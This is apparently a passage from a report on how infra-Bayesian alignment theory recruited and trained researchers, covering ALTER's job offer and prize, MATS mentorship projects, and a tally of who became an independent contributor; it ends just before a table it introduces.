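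A reader asked who would be ideal for the job and was told perhaps Maria-Florina Balcan or Constantinos Daskalakis, both well-known computer science professors. Another reader replied that they almost certainly earned more already, and had tenure and excellent graduate students. Someone with a bachelor's degree in mathematics, partway through a master's in computer science, asked whether to apply. The reply was that ALTER wanted people who could already contribute at a very high level, but was willing to discuss funding or training separately. Someone else asked how to build the skills for this work and was advised to go through the 2020 sequence, starting with *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, and then help with the problem sets or get in touch.

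ALTER eventually closed the position and thanked the applicants. It didn't announce a name, so it isn't clear whether anyone got the job.

In September 2022, ALTER offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda submitted before 1 October 2023. The eight eligible topics included infra-Bayesian logic, the open questions in the article on physicalism, and reinforcement learning with irreversible actions. An entry had to contain a new theorem that was difficult to prove, or an unexpected definition with many natural properties. Kosoy listed results by the founders as examples of the standard, including a definition from *Basic Inframeasure Theory* and the theorems about it. She would choose three finalists, and a panel of judges would score each out of 16. If no finalist scored at least 12, ALTER would keep the money.

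Kosoy's main reason for the prize was to find people to hire. ALTER would consider the winners for research jobs on what it called a "fast track", but didn't guarantee to hire them. It also didn't promise mentoring, because the contest was partly meant to identify researchers who could manage with little guidance. Contestants could ask technical questions on the founders' chat server, and Kosoy expected to comment on well-written research proposals.

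One reader was glad to have more than a year's notice, because other contests on the forum had closed before they could enter. Another was excited but felt "far from good enough" to contribute. ALTER received one submission, which did not merit the prize. It was evidently by Lorxus, who posted *My submission to the ALTER Prize* on LessWrong on 30 September 2023, the day before the deadline. Lorxus had published *Untangling Infrabayesianism* two months earlier.

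A commenter under Abram Demski's job advertisement had warned that few people will do months of work for a chance at a prize. The ALTER prize was about a hundred times Wentworth's original $500, but it had the same problem. For a mathematician with a one-in-five chance of winning, the expected payment would have been $10,000, a sixth of the lowest salary ALTER had offered in April, and they would first have had to learn the theory unpaid.

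### How Kosoy chose and taught her scholars

The MATS fellowship, then called SERI MATS, paid people while they learned. Kosoy joined as a mentor for the Winter 2022 cohort; *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, which covered that summer, did not list her as a mentor. Applicants for the winter cohort had a month, until 24 October, to send a CV and answer selection questions that each mentor set separately. The organizers warned that some questions were quite hard, and that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones.

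Successful applicants began with six weeks of online training, at 10 to 20 hours a week. Selected scholars then did eight weeks of full-time research in Berkeley, California, and some could stay for another two months. The Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on catastrophic risks, paid $6,000 for the training and $16,000 for the Berkeley phase. Mentors met their scholars for an hour or two a week. Mentors chose the initial research directions, but the organizers expected scholars to develop their own as the programme went on.

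Without an extension, this came to between 380 and 440 hours. Parker and Garrod had each needed about 200 hours to learn the theory before they could start their videos. A scholar who learned at the same rate would have had 180 to 240 hours left for research, or about five or six full-time weeks. Few mathematicians could learn a new field, find a problem in it and solve that problem in the time available, so it made sense for Kosoy to supply the problem.

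Kosoy mentored her second cohort in the winter of 2023–24. She joined at the last moment, so MATS did not include her in the list of mentors it announced that autumn. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the organizers' report (Rocket, Vaughan, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2024), lists her as one of seven returning mentors. The research phase ran for ten weeks, from 8 January to 15 March, with a stipend of $4,800 a month. Across all streams, 63 of 429 applicants got in, but acceptance rates for individual mentors ranged from 2.6 to 33 percent.

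It isn't clear how many scholars Kosoy had in either winter. Viktoria Malyasova, who had helped test the infra-exercises, and David Matolcsi were in the first cohort. A user called Yegreg also posted a project on quantum logic from a SERI MATS research sprint in February 2023. Ali Cataltepe was in the second cohort. After the first cohort, Kosoy said that the cohort's most impressive work was still unpublished. By 2025, she was giving new applicants five completed projects by her scholars as examples.

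MATS's page for Kosoy's stream, *Agent Foundations*, describes the applicants she was looking for. They should have proved difficult original theorems and turned a vague idea into a precise mathematical problem. They should also know the theory of computation, probability, topology and functional analysis, and be able to write in a clear academic style. ALTER wanted much the same from a salaried researcher, although the fellowship came with supervision. The page also links to Matolcsi's critical review of infra-Bayesianism.

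Applicants had to solve a set of mathematical problems. After the deadline for the second cohort, someone asked how they should have approached the problems. They thought they could write tedious proofs for two of them but had no method for a third, and wondered what knowledge or skill the problems were meant to test. Applicants who failed would have learned more if they could have compared their attempts with a solution. Rocket and colleagues defended hard applications in general, arguing that past applicants often found the problems fun and useful practice, and that mentors had too little time to accept every good candidate. They acknowledged that the process put off some promising people.

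According to MATS, Kosoy held a one-hour group video call each week, usually answered Slack messages within a day or two, and gave detailed feedback on drafts. The second cohort also heard the lectures that she later released as videos. A group call suits a mentor with little time because it takes an hour however many scholars attend. In a survey by Rocket and colleagues, 95 percent of the mentors said that taking on another scholar would have slowed their own research projects.

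### The typical project

The fullest description of the projects Kosoy sets is in her announcement from the following year. Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, explained that a participant usually takes an existing idea from the agenda and writes a forum post about it that is more detailed or rigorous than anything available. They may also prove basic results that others need before they can investigate the idea further.

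Malyasova's project fits this description closely. Kosoy had written a comment about "mortal population games", in which players in a large population meet one another round after round. Each player survives a round with probability γ, and newborns with no memories replace those who die. The population always settles into the same age distribution, in which a fraction (1 − γ)γ^k of the players have survived k rounds. If γ is 0.9, for example, 10 percent of the players are newborns, 9 percent have played one round and 8.1 percent have played two.

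The ages settle, but the players' memories, and therefore their actions, might not. In an invented example, newborns choose action A and everyone else does the opposite of whatever their last opponent did. If a share x of the population chooses A in one round, the share in the next is 0.1 + 0.9(1 − x). If everyone chooses A at first, the share falls to 10 percent, jumps to 91 percent and drops to 18 percent. The swings slowly shrink, and the share approaches 1/1.9, or about 53 percent, which is a fixed point because a population that starts there stays there. In the comment, Kosoy considered whether such points exist in general, for players with any policies and with memories that can grow without limit.

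Malyasova (2023), in *Fixed points in mortal population games*, explained why this mattered for a theory of intelligence and wrote down proofs of the statements in Kosoy's comment. Malyasova presented it as an account of an intended research direction from the first part of the winter programme, not as finished research. ALTER's lists included the larger question behind it of how far infra-Bayesianism helps agents that have to learn about one another. The question and the claims were Kosoy's, and Malyasova's contribution was to give the research a secure starting point.

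Some attempts to make a sketch rigorous failed. Infra-Bayesian logic, the use of credal sets as logical statements that Kosoy had described to Filan in 2021, was on both of ALTER's lists. *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, from July 2023, describes several candidate constructions and reports that none worked. Some difficulty was to be expected, because credal sets don't obey all the usual rules for rearranging "and" and "or", so a language for building complicated hypotheses out of simple ones can't rely on those rules. A negative result like this can save the next person months of work, but it is a discouraging outcome for a first project.

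### Haggling between infra-Bayesian agents

Another project was about agents that play the same game against each other indefinitely. Kosoy had drafted an argument that infra-Bayesian agents would in effect bargain, and would usually reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The MATS scholar hannagabor expanded the draft into *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024), a post for people looking for a research direction. It came out two months after the second cohort's research phase ended, so it probably belongs to that cohort.

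Each player has a finite list of hypotheses about the others. A hypothesis rules out some of the things the others might do and leaves the rest to Murphy. The player then repeats four steps:

1. Discard every hypothesis that the game so far has contradicted.
2. From the rest, keep the ones under which the player can guarantee itself the highest reward.
3. Choose one of these at random, using the prior.
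4. Play the best policy for that hypothesis until another player does something it rules out, then go back to step 1.

The agents in the 2020 sequence take a prior-weighted average over their hypotheses. These players instead act as if the most favourable hypothesis they haven't ruled out is true, though they still plan for the worst case within it.

A prisoner's dilemma with invented payoffs shows how bargaining can arise from this. Alice and Bob each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Alice has three hypotheses. Under the first, Bob always cooperates, so she can earn 3 a round by defecting. Under the second, Bob may do anything until she has cooperated once and then defected once, but after that he cooperates whenever she does, so she can earn 2 a round in the long run by cooperating. Under the third, Bob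 may do anything at all, so she can guarantee herself at most 1 a round, by defecting. Bob has the same three hypotheses about Alice.

In round 1 both players bet on their first hypothesis and defect, which refutes it for both of them. They move on to the second hypothesis, cooperating in round 2 and defecting in round 3. From round 4 they cooperate forever, since neither sees anything that contradicts the second hypothesis. The moves in rounds 2 and 3 work like a password, and hannagabor calls hypotheses of this kind password hypotheses.

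This works only because both players finish their passwords at the same time. If Bob's password required one more defection, he would defect in round 4, when Alice already expected cooperation. She would drop her second hypothesis and defect from then on. Players therefore need many passwords of different lengths to have a good chance of finishing together before they run out.

When the players have more hypotheses, each starts out expecting to exploit the other most of the time and gradually lowers its demands as the game proves those expectations wrong. A player with fewer ambitious hypotheses gives way sooner and may end up with a worse deal, so the outcome depends partly on the players' priors.

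The post by hannagabor proves two results. The first applies to a player with a finite number of hypotheses. If one of them is true, the player's reward converges to at least what that hypothesis guarantees as the player cares more about the distant future. The game never refutes the true hypothesis, so the player only bets on hypotheses that are at least as favourable, and it eventually stops switching because there are finitely many. The second result extends this to the infinite class of all such hypotheses by letting the player consider more of them the more it cares about the future.

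Both results require that a player can try out a hypothesis without ruining its chances under the others. This fails against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, because a single experiment does permanent damage. Neither result shows that players reach an efficient outcome. The conjecture, still unproven, is that in a two-player game the players either end up close to a Pareto-efficient outcome, or one of them gets only what it could have guaranteed by itself. The argument for it is informal, and the hypotheses can't describe an opponent who acts at random with fixed probabilities. Kosoy has since called the idea potentially important for understanding how agents interact, but she doesn't think anyone has even stated a rigorous conjecture yet.

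hannagabor turned Kosoy's draft into definitions and an algorithm that other people can study, with a separate guarantee for each player. The claim about bargaining that motivated the project has not yet been proved.

### String machines

Cataltepe's project belongs to Kosoy's wider agenda more than to infra-Bayesianism itself, and uses category theory instead of sets of distributions. It came out of MATS 5.0, the programme's fifth round, in winter 2023–24. The results first appeared in a forum post, *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, and then in a self-contained paper of the same title by Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024), which lists Kosoy as the mentor.

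The project concerns learners whose hypotheses are finite-state machines, like the ones in Matolcsi's example. Existing learning algorithms take longer the more states a machine has, and a machine that is easy to describe can have very many. For instance, to check whether the tenth character from the end of a string of 0s and 1s is a 1, a machine has to keep track of the last ten characters, which takes 1,024 states. Cataltepe and Kosoy wanted a language in which the complexity of a hypothesis is closer to the length of its description.

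String machines wire together small components called transducers, each of which reads a string and writes another. The framework already existed when Cataltepe began, but it had no general way to limit running time. For example, ten transducers in a row that each double their input produce a string 1,024 times as long as the original, and a hundred would produce one too long for any computer to store.

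Cataltepe gave every string and component a "degree" measuring its size, and proved that the output size of a finite-state transducer is at most linear in the sizes of its inputs. The same is true of any fixed arrangement of such transducers. If the arrangement grows, the work increases only polynomially as long as the number of steps that multiply the length, rather than add to it, grows at most logarithmically with the number of transducers. In a chain of 1,000 transducers where only ten double their input, the doublings contribute a factor of 1,024, compared with 2^1000 if every transducer doubled its input.

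The second half of the project is about what these machines can recognize. Cataltepe conjectured that string machines built from finite-state transducers can recognize only what a single finite-state machine could, and sketched a proof. They become more powerful with a "meta-vertex", a component that lets one machine build another and run it. Cataltepe used this to recognize palindromes of any length, which no finite-state machine can do. One transducer reads the word and creates a test for each letter, with the test for the last letter first. Each test removes the first letter of its input if it matches and rejects the word if it doesn't. For "level", the tests remove l, e, v, e and l, and nothing is left. For "lever", the first test is for r, but the first letter is l, so the test rejects the word.

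*Time complexity for deterministic string machines* ends with a list of unsolved problems, such as what machines with a meta-vertex can recognize in general and how to handle machines that act at random. Its bounds are proven, so this project got further towards its goal than the haggling project. But it filled a gap in an existing framework, and Kosoy was still offering string machines as a project topic a year later.

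### The programme that did not run

In February 2025, Kosoy proposed her own mentorship programme, to run from about 31 May to 31 August. She expected to accept two to four people and pay them a stipend. She would do most of the mentoring herself, through weekly video calls and text messages. In June, everyone would meet for a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe, with travel and lodging paid. The best participants would become leading candidates for grants or jobs she hoped to create.

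The entry requirements were again those of a research post. Kosoy expected most applicants to be PhD students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science, and required all of them to have proved non-trivial original theorems. She also wanted people who were at least considering a long-term career in AI alignment, and preferred those with a publication or preprint. In early April, applicants would receive a test of several mathematical problems, which they would have until 1 May to return.

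A reader said that applying would take a lot of time and asked to see the list of projects before deciding. Kosoy added nine examples, including string machines, metacognitive agents and the learnability of decision rules for credal sets. She later commented that interest had been "modest" so far, and asked people who had decided against applying, or who thought they qualified but weren't interested, what had held them back and what would change their minds.

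Only one person answered. They had put off deciding whether to apply until after an online learning theory course, because the timing had made the course and the fellowship seem vaguely affiliated. Gergely Szucs and Alex Flint were running the course that spring to prepare people for this kind of research. One reply can't explain why interest was low in general. Kosoy most wanted to hear from qualified mathematicians who weren't interested, but they had little reason to be reading the thread.

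Kosoy cancelled that year's programme for lack of funding. The stipends need not have been a large expense. At the rate MATS paid in 2024, they would have cost $57,600 for four people over three months, though the workshop would have added to that. She suggested that people who wanted her as a mentor apply to the fellowship at PIBBSS, an organization that connects AI safety with research on intelligent behaviour in nature and society. Its three-month summer programme pairs fellows, most of them PhD students or postdocs, with alignment researchers. It isn't clear whether Kosoy supervised anyone there in 2025 or 2026, or whether she had another stream at MATS in those years.

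She also looked for money to take on one person for longer. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* is Kosoy's undated request for about a year's salary and costs for a third researcher at CORAL, whose team she listed as herself and Appel. She planned to find someone suitable, train them and write papers together. The main risks she saw were that she might not find anyone, that the person might not be skilled enough, or that the research direction might fail. CORAL's work had cost about $400,000 over the previous year, paid for by several funders including MIRI and the British government's research agency ARIA. The request raised no money.

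## Counting who became an independent contributor

Kosoy failed to raise money for a third researcher at CORAL, but in October 2026 she published an infra-Bayesian paper with another CORAL author, Vinayak Pathak. He might be the kind of recruit that six years of explainers and fellowships had aimed for, or he might be a trained learning theorist who could have done this work without them. A count of people who became independent contributors needs rules for cases like his.

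### Four levels and the evidence for each

A reader has studied some of the theory and left public evidence of it, such as a comment or a solution to an exercise. A writer of explainers has published material that teaches existing results. A supervised contributor has published a new result or formal analysis on a project that Kosoy or Appel set or oversaw. An independent contributor is anyone other than Kosoy and Appel who has published new infra-Bayesian work on a question they chose themselves and worked on without either founder's supervision. This report counts each person at the highest level their published work supports.

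A name on a post is enough to identify a writer of explainers. The most useful evidence for telling supervised contributors from independent ones is who set the question. Malyasova wrote down proofs of claims from one of Kosoy's comments, and hannagabor expanded Kosoy's draft, so both count as supervised. A founder's name among the mentors or co-authors is weaker evidence of supervision, since equals also write papers together. Thanks for comments on a draft are very little evidence. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), Kosoy thanks her spouse, Marcus Ogren, and Appel for reading drafts, though neither would be considered her supervisor.

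New work published after a fellowship ends is a good sign that someone can work without its support. Only supervision by a founder counts against independence here, because the question is whether other people can develop the theory without Kosoy and Appel. Kosoy's own *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) was a master's thesis supervised by Shai Shalev-Shwartz.

The names come from three places. The first is LessWrong's infra-Bayesianism tag, which covered 69 posts in May 2026. Kosoy and Appel wrote or co-wrote at least 22 of them, and 23 other people appear as sole authors. Many of the 23 are not contributors. One wrote a short post called *Against Infrabayesianism*, and another wrote an essay on the history of rationalism that is by far the most popular item under the tag. The list could also miss contributors who only co-wrote posts, such as *Infra-Bayesian Logic*.

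The second source is the 48 posts and comments that link to the opening post by Diffractor and Vanessa. Ten are comments, and most of the rest are career guides, announcements, other explainers or general posts about Bayesian reasoning. None of the 48 added anyone to the count. The third source, research papers from 2021 to 2026, added most of the newest names.

### Who writes the papers

Three of the five infra-Bayesian papers released since 2024 are by the founders alone. All five concern learning, and three deal with bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and collects a reward. In Kosoy's thesis, each arm has a credal set (a set of probability distributions) that the learner doesn't know. In every round an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set, and regret measures how far the learner falls short of the best worst-case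 reward. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), published at the Conference on Learning Theory, extends this to a much wider range of decision problems. Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* is about learners that may predict several labels at once.

The thesis proved that a learner could keep its regret low, but it gave no efficient way to compute what the learner should do. Kosoy later commented that this was probably just because nobody had got around to it. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) solves a special case in which the set of arms and the set of outcomes are each a ball and every hypothesis consists of linear constraints. The learner's regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, which is about 1,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

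Their first method would have allowed about 10,000. It plays the same arm for a fixed number of rounds, averages the outcomes, then updates its estimate of what the adversary can do. The better method stops as soon as the outcomes contradict the current estimate strongly enough. Small changes to the problem remove any such shortcut. For example, if the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient general method almost certainly doesn't exist.

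Pathak learned to do research outside infra-Bayesianism. ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine learning research, lists six of his papers from 2020 to 2026, on subjects such as learning from data that an adversary has tampered with. Two appeared at the same 2025 conference as Appel and Kosoy's. But he had seen at least one of the recruitment efforts, because he was the reader who asked for the project list of Kosoy's cancelled mentorship programme. How he came to join CORAL is not public.

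Some of the credit for this paper belongs to an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that they proved the hardness results and the weaker bound mostly by themselves. The model then used their notes to improve the bound to the square root.

### A paper without a founder

The fifth paper is the only one that does not list Kosoy or Appel as an author, mentor or funder. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, built for small problems with finitely many outcomes. The program stores a belief as a short list of a-measures, because only the corner points of the set can give the lowest value. After an observation, it updates each a-measure as in the coin game.

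One test has two arms. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an adversary may choose new probabilities each round. The agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4. A Bayesian agent has to choose a prior first, and some priors favour the first arm, but Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second.

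The agent also played Newcomb's problem, with $10 in the closed box and $1 in the open one. If Omega is right with probability α, taking one box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so one box is better whenever α is above 0.55. The agent switched to one box at that point. Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs and Omega's accuracy in advance, so it did not have to learn anything.

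The most informative test involves a trap. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in a "risky" world the better arm also occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether its world is risky. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, its median regret was about 10, compared with about 610 for a Bayesian that had assumed only a 1 percent chance of a risky world. A Bayesian with the correct prior of 99 percent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior. The arms differ by 0.4 a round in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times. The infra-Bayesian agent is protected against a badly wrong prior, but this protection increases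 its regret when the world is safe.

This work is modest but new, and its fifteen authors call it a proof of concept. Fourteen of them share first authorship and were mentees in a stream run by the fifteenth, Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago. The stream was part of SPAR, a programme in which people apply to join mentored AI safety projects. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026 and does not require research experience.

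Rapoport therefore counts as an independent contributor, assuming he set the direction of the stream, as mentors in such programmes normally do. The mentees fit neither level of contributor exactly, because they joined a project led by a supervisor who was not a founder.

### The borderline cases

Of the known MATS scholars, Gergely Szucs, who posts as Yegreg, went furthest toward independent work. A year after his sprint project on quantum logic, he published *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* as sole author. It was several times as long as the sprint project. Kosoy wrote in *Agent Foundations track in MATS*, her announcement for the second cohort, that one scholar from the first now held a long-term position working on her agenda. This was probably Szucs, who by early 2025 had been working with her for about two years. Because they worked so closely, it is hard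 to know how far the later project was his own idea.

Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which deals with physicalism's monotonicity principle, in April 2025, also as sole author. He did not come through a fellowship. He is Kosoy's spouse and edited her lecture videos, so he could discuss the theory with a founder at any time. His sole authorship therefore doesn't establish whether he worked independently.

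Cole Wyeth came from research on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that considers every computable environment. In April 2025 Wyeth posted an account of semimeasures, which are like probability distributions but may sum to less than 1. He joked in the title that he had "invented" a theory and all he got was imprecise probability. In December he posted a paper that extends AIXI to more general goals. Both posts carry the infra-Bayesianism tag, and nothing suggests that a founder supervised them. It is unclear whether this work is infra-Bayesian or belongs to a neighbouring theory that uses similar mathematics.

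Lorxus chose a topic and entered the ALTER prize without a mentor. The entry didn't win, but new work can fall short of the standard for a $50,000 prize, so Lorxus could still count as an independent contributor.

David Matolcsi wrote his critical review near the end of his MATS fellowship. Two months later he posted an argument that infra-Bayesianism leads naturally to the monotonicity principle and that this is a problem. A founder probably didn't assign him that question. But the post takes about four minutes to read and is more a criticism than new theory.

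Pathak, the last of these cases, is his paper's corresponding author, and his publications suggest that he is more a colleague than a student. But Kosoy devised the framework, identified the gap, and co-wrote the solution.

A looser rule would include a few other posts that relate infra-Bayesianism to other ideas, such as Pablo Villalobos's 2022 comparison of infradistributions with causal abstractions and Cleo Nardo's 2024 survey of several kinds of uncertainty. The tag also has two more explainers from 2022, one by a user called Jan and one by Martín Soto, who summarized Kosoy's proposal for an aligned AI based on physicalism.

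In the table, "none listed" means that neither the tag nor the papers include later infra-Bayesian work by that person.

| Person | Route in | Main output | Founder's part | Later infra-Bayesian work | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adamShimi | Read the sequence | Guide to the sequence, 2021 | Both helped | None listed | Explainer |
| Jan | Not stated | Short explainer, 2022 | None known | None listed | Explainer |
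| Soto | Not stated | Summary of Kosoy's proposal, 2022 | None known | None listed | Explainer |
| Larsen | Not stated | Explainer and exercises, 2022 | Appel co-wrote the exercises | None listed | Explainer |
| Parker and Garrod | Summer fellowship | Exercises and videos, 2022 | Appel mentored them | None listed | Explainer |
| CarolusRenniusVitellius | Not stated | Elementary introduction, 2023 | None known | None listed | Explainer |
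| Gelb | MIRI commission | *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, 2025 | Both gave feedback | None listed | Explainer |
| Malyasova | Tested exercises, then MATS | Mortal population games, 2023 | Kosoy set the question | None listed | Supervised |
| hannagabor | MATS | Haggling, 2024 | Kosoy drafted the argument | None listed | Supervised |
| Cataltepe | MATS | String machines, 2024 | Kosoy mentored and co-wrote | None listed | Supervised, on the wider agenda |
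| SPAR mentees (14) | SPAR | Learning agent, 2026 | None known | Too early to say | Supervised, but not by a founder |
| Szucs | MATS | Quantum logic, 2023 | Works with Kosoy | Quantum mechanics, 2024 | Borderline |
| Matolcsi | MATS | Critical review, 2023 | Kosoy mentored him | Monotonicity argument and prize explainer, 2023 | Borderline |
| Lorxus | Own study | Explainer, 2023 | None known | ALTER prize entry, 2023 | Borderline |
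| Ogren | Kosoy's spouse | Non-monotonic physicalism, 2025 | Unclear | None listed | Borderline |
| Wyeth | Research on AIXI | Semimeasures, 2025 | None known | General goals for AIXI, 2025 | Borderline |
| Pathak | Academic learning theory | Robust bandits, 2026 | Kosoy co-wrote | Too early to say | Borderline |
| Rapoport | Not stated | Learning agent, 2026 | None known | Too early to say | Independent |

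The low count of independent contributors is one, Rapoport. The high count is seven, which adds Szucs, Matolcsi, Lorxus, Ogren, Wyeth and Pathak. The high count excludes the SPAR mentees, who would raise it to 21, because a student who joins a mentor's project for a few months has not chosen the research question.

Under the strict rule, someone who produced a small demonstration counts, but Szucs and Pathak don't because they worked alongside Kosoy, even though their work was probably more demanding. If Kosoy and Appel stopped working on the theory, Szucs and Pathak would be among the people most likely to continue it. Someone interested in the theory's survival might reasonably count them too, for a total of three.

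Two of the seven came through MATS. Pathak and Wyeth came from neighbouring research, and Lorxus from self-study. Nobody seems to have come from the academic field of imprecise probability, although its researchers work on closely related objects. For example, Aryal and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Edalat and two co-authors on credal sets and domain theory, a combination close to the subject of a 2021 post by Appel. The count excludes researchers who study credal sets without using Kosoy and Appel's theory.

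### Two people, three people

In his February 2023 review, Matolcsi wrote that infra-Bayesianism had so few results because basically only two people had worked on it for a few years. The posts under the tag support this. Apart from explainers and commentary, outsiders had by then produced only a few short posts, such as Villalobos's comparison, a project proposal and Szucs's sprint project.

The situation has changed only slightly since then. Most of the people in the table published one or two pieces on the theory and then stopped. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists three names under the learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy, Appel and Szucs) and estimates that the agenda has the equivalent of three full-time researchers. The number working on infra-Bayesianism is probably lower, since it is only part of that agenda. Counting Pathak, there might now be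 four regular contributors.

Matolcsi also reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people in the world fully understood the 2020 sequence. A commenter asked who the third was and suggested Matolcsi, who had already written that after three and a half months he wasn't even close to understanding the theory in real detail.

This number counts people who have published, not people who know the whole sequence. Someone who had checked every proof in the sequence but published nothing would count here as a reader. People can also contribute without knowing all of it. Kosoy and Pathak's paper uses credal sets but not a-measures, so a learning theorist could work on it without the hardest parts of *Basic Inframeasure Theory*. The estimate of three may still have been right in 2026, even though more people were publishing.

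MATS judges its scholars by a broader standard. Rocket and colleagues asked mentors to assess 56 scholars from the winter of 2023–24. The mentors thought 77 percent could write a first-author paper for a top conference and 41 percent could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab. They also rated how strongly they believed that a scholar should get support to continue, giving an average of 8.1 out of 10. Of the five scholars known to have worked with Kosoy, only Szucs published new infra-Bayesian work a year or more after first appearing in the programme.

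One in five is well below 77 percent, but the two figures are only roughly comparable. The mentors were predicting what people could do rather than recording what they later did, and most of the mentors worked on other subjects. Five is also a very small sample, and Kosoy may have had other scholars who published nothing. Most importantly, MATS wants people to work on AI safety in general. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Matolcsi's later critique of the Alignment Research Center's agenda among that year's work. This is a success for MATS, even though a count of infra-Bayesian researchers would suggest that he had left.

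### Causes and missing people

The public record is rarely enough to credit a contributor to whatever they read or attended first. Aryal and colleagues left the most evidence, citing two of Gelb's posts, two from the 2020 sequence and Kosoy's 2023 summary of her agenda. Gelb's posts don't explain the update rule that the team's agent uses, so somebody on the team must have learned it elsewhere, most likely from the founders' posts. The citations don't show which of the fifteen authors read each source, or whether Gelb's introduction persuaded anyone to start.

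The table also can't show who would have come anyway. When Rocket and colleagues asked scholars what they would most likely have done without MATS, 24 percent chose independent alignment research without a mentor and 13 percent chose it with one. So perhaps a third of that cohort would have done alignment research regardless. Rocket and colleagues surveyed every stream and didn't ask whether scholars would have picked the same topic. Without MATS, Malyasova, who was already testing exercises before she joined, might have continued with infra-Bayesianism by herself, while Szucs might never have met Kosoy.

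Unpublished work leaves a larger gap in the count. The most impressive work from Kosoy's first cohort was still unpublished when she announced the second, so one of her best scholars may be missing from the table or listed only for lesser work. ALTER may have hired a mathematician in 2022 who never published anything labeled infra-Bayesian. Pseudonyms are a smaller problem, since one person can post on the forum under two names.

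## What limited the number

Five explanations for the small number of contributors are worth testing: the theory was badly explained, few people know the mathematics, people doubted that the theory would justify the effort, mentors had too little time and money, or newcomers had too few problems they could finish. All five are probably true to some extent, but each implies something different about who should have joined, who should have left, and when.

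### Poor exposition

Abram Demski thought in 2022 that the existing posts were driving nearly everyone away. If this was the main limit, more people should have contributed after Brittany Gelb began publishing her introduction on 1 May 2025. As a rough test, LessWrong's infra-Bayesianism tag lists eight posts from the year before that date. From the year after, it lists Gelb's nine posts and only two others, Cole Wyeth's paper on AIXI and *Against Infrabayesianism*, which had a score of −15. As of May 2026, it listed no posts from 2026.

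This test may be too harsh. The tag leaves out most research papers, including a 2026 paper by Aryal and colleagues that cites two of Gelb's posts. Learning the theory also takes time. Parker and Garrod each studied for about 200 hours before they made their videos. Someone who started when Gelb's last part came out in December 2025 and studied for five hours a week would not have reached 200 hours until September 2026.

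The older explainers have had longer to bring people in. By the end of September 2023, a newcomer could choose among adamShimi's guide, an exercise sheet, a video series and several gentler introductions. The infra-Bayesianism tag has only five posts from 2024. Kosoy wrote two, her former MATS scholars wrote two, and Cleo Nardo's survey of kinds of uncertainty was the only one from outside that group.

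David Matolcsi's experience is also hard to blame on unclear writing alone. He could ask Kosoy questions directly for more than three months, and he still didn't come close to understanding the theory in detail. Better writing would probably have brought more people as far as he got, but by then he knew enough to judge the theory, and he decided to work on something else.

### Mathematics that few people know

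If the mathematics were the main limit, trained mathematicians who tried the theory should have stayed with it, and other people should have achieved little. Vinayak Pathak, who was already publishing in learning theory, fits this prediction. So does a commenter on one of Matolcsi's posts who thought Murphy should push events towards whatever random disturbance would produce, not towards the worst outcome. Random changes to a working city make it worse, but meteorites falling on a minefield would clear some of the mines. The commenter was an outsider with their own question about the theory, but admitted not knowing enough pure mathematics to tell what the change would do to the existing proofs.

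Infra-Bayesian physicalism is even harder. If an agent is uncertain about just three yes-or-no computations, there are 8 possible combinations of answers. These combinations have 256 subsets, each representing what the physical universe might reveal about the answers. There are 1,024 ways to pair a subset with a combination inside it, and a single hypothesis is a set of measures over those pairs. Matolcsi struggled greatly to calculate even the simplest toy example.

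Matolcsi, who had a background in pure mathematics, applied to Kosoy's stream because it seemed to be the alignment research closest to his expertise. He met others with the same background who had become convinced that alignment mattered and then chose infra-Bayesianism because it was the most mathematical proposal. He came to think this was a poor way to choose a topic, and compared himself to a man with only a hammer, desperately looking for nails. He didn't think this applied to Kosoy, who he believed would switch to programming or philosophy if she thought it more important.

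Mathematicians were evidently easier to attract to the theory than to keep. Paul Rapoport's mentees, who needed no research experience to join, helped build a working agent for small problems. The mathematics limits who can prove new theorems about physicalism or infinite histories, but some useful work involves neither topic.

### Doubt that the theory repays the effort

Matolcsi made the fullest case for doubt in his critical review of February 2023. He wrote it for his self of half a year earlier, when he was thinking of applying to work with Kosoy and knew almost nothing about the theory. He supported Kosoy continuing the work and stressed that his criticism wasn't aimed at her.

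His main complaint was that the theory had "surprisingly few actual results". The posts began by describing problems, and he had assumed that the many formulas that followed solved most of them. Instead he found mainly definitions and conjectures. He looked for useful properties that could be proved about infra-Bayesian agents but not about AIXI, and rarely found one. In retrospect this didn't surprise him, because the problems are hard.

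He went through the known weaknesses of AIXI one at a time, then physicalism. The last column of this table lists the work that has appeared since.

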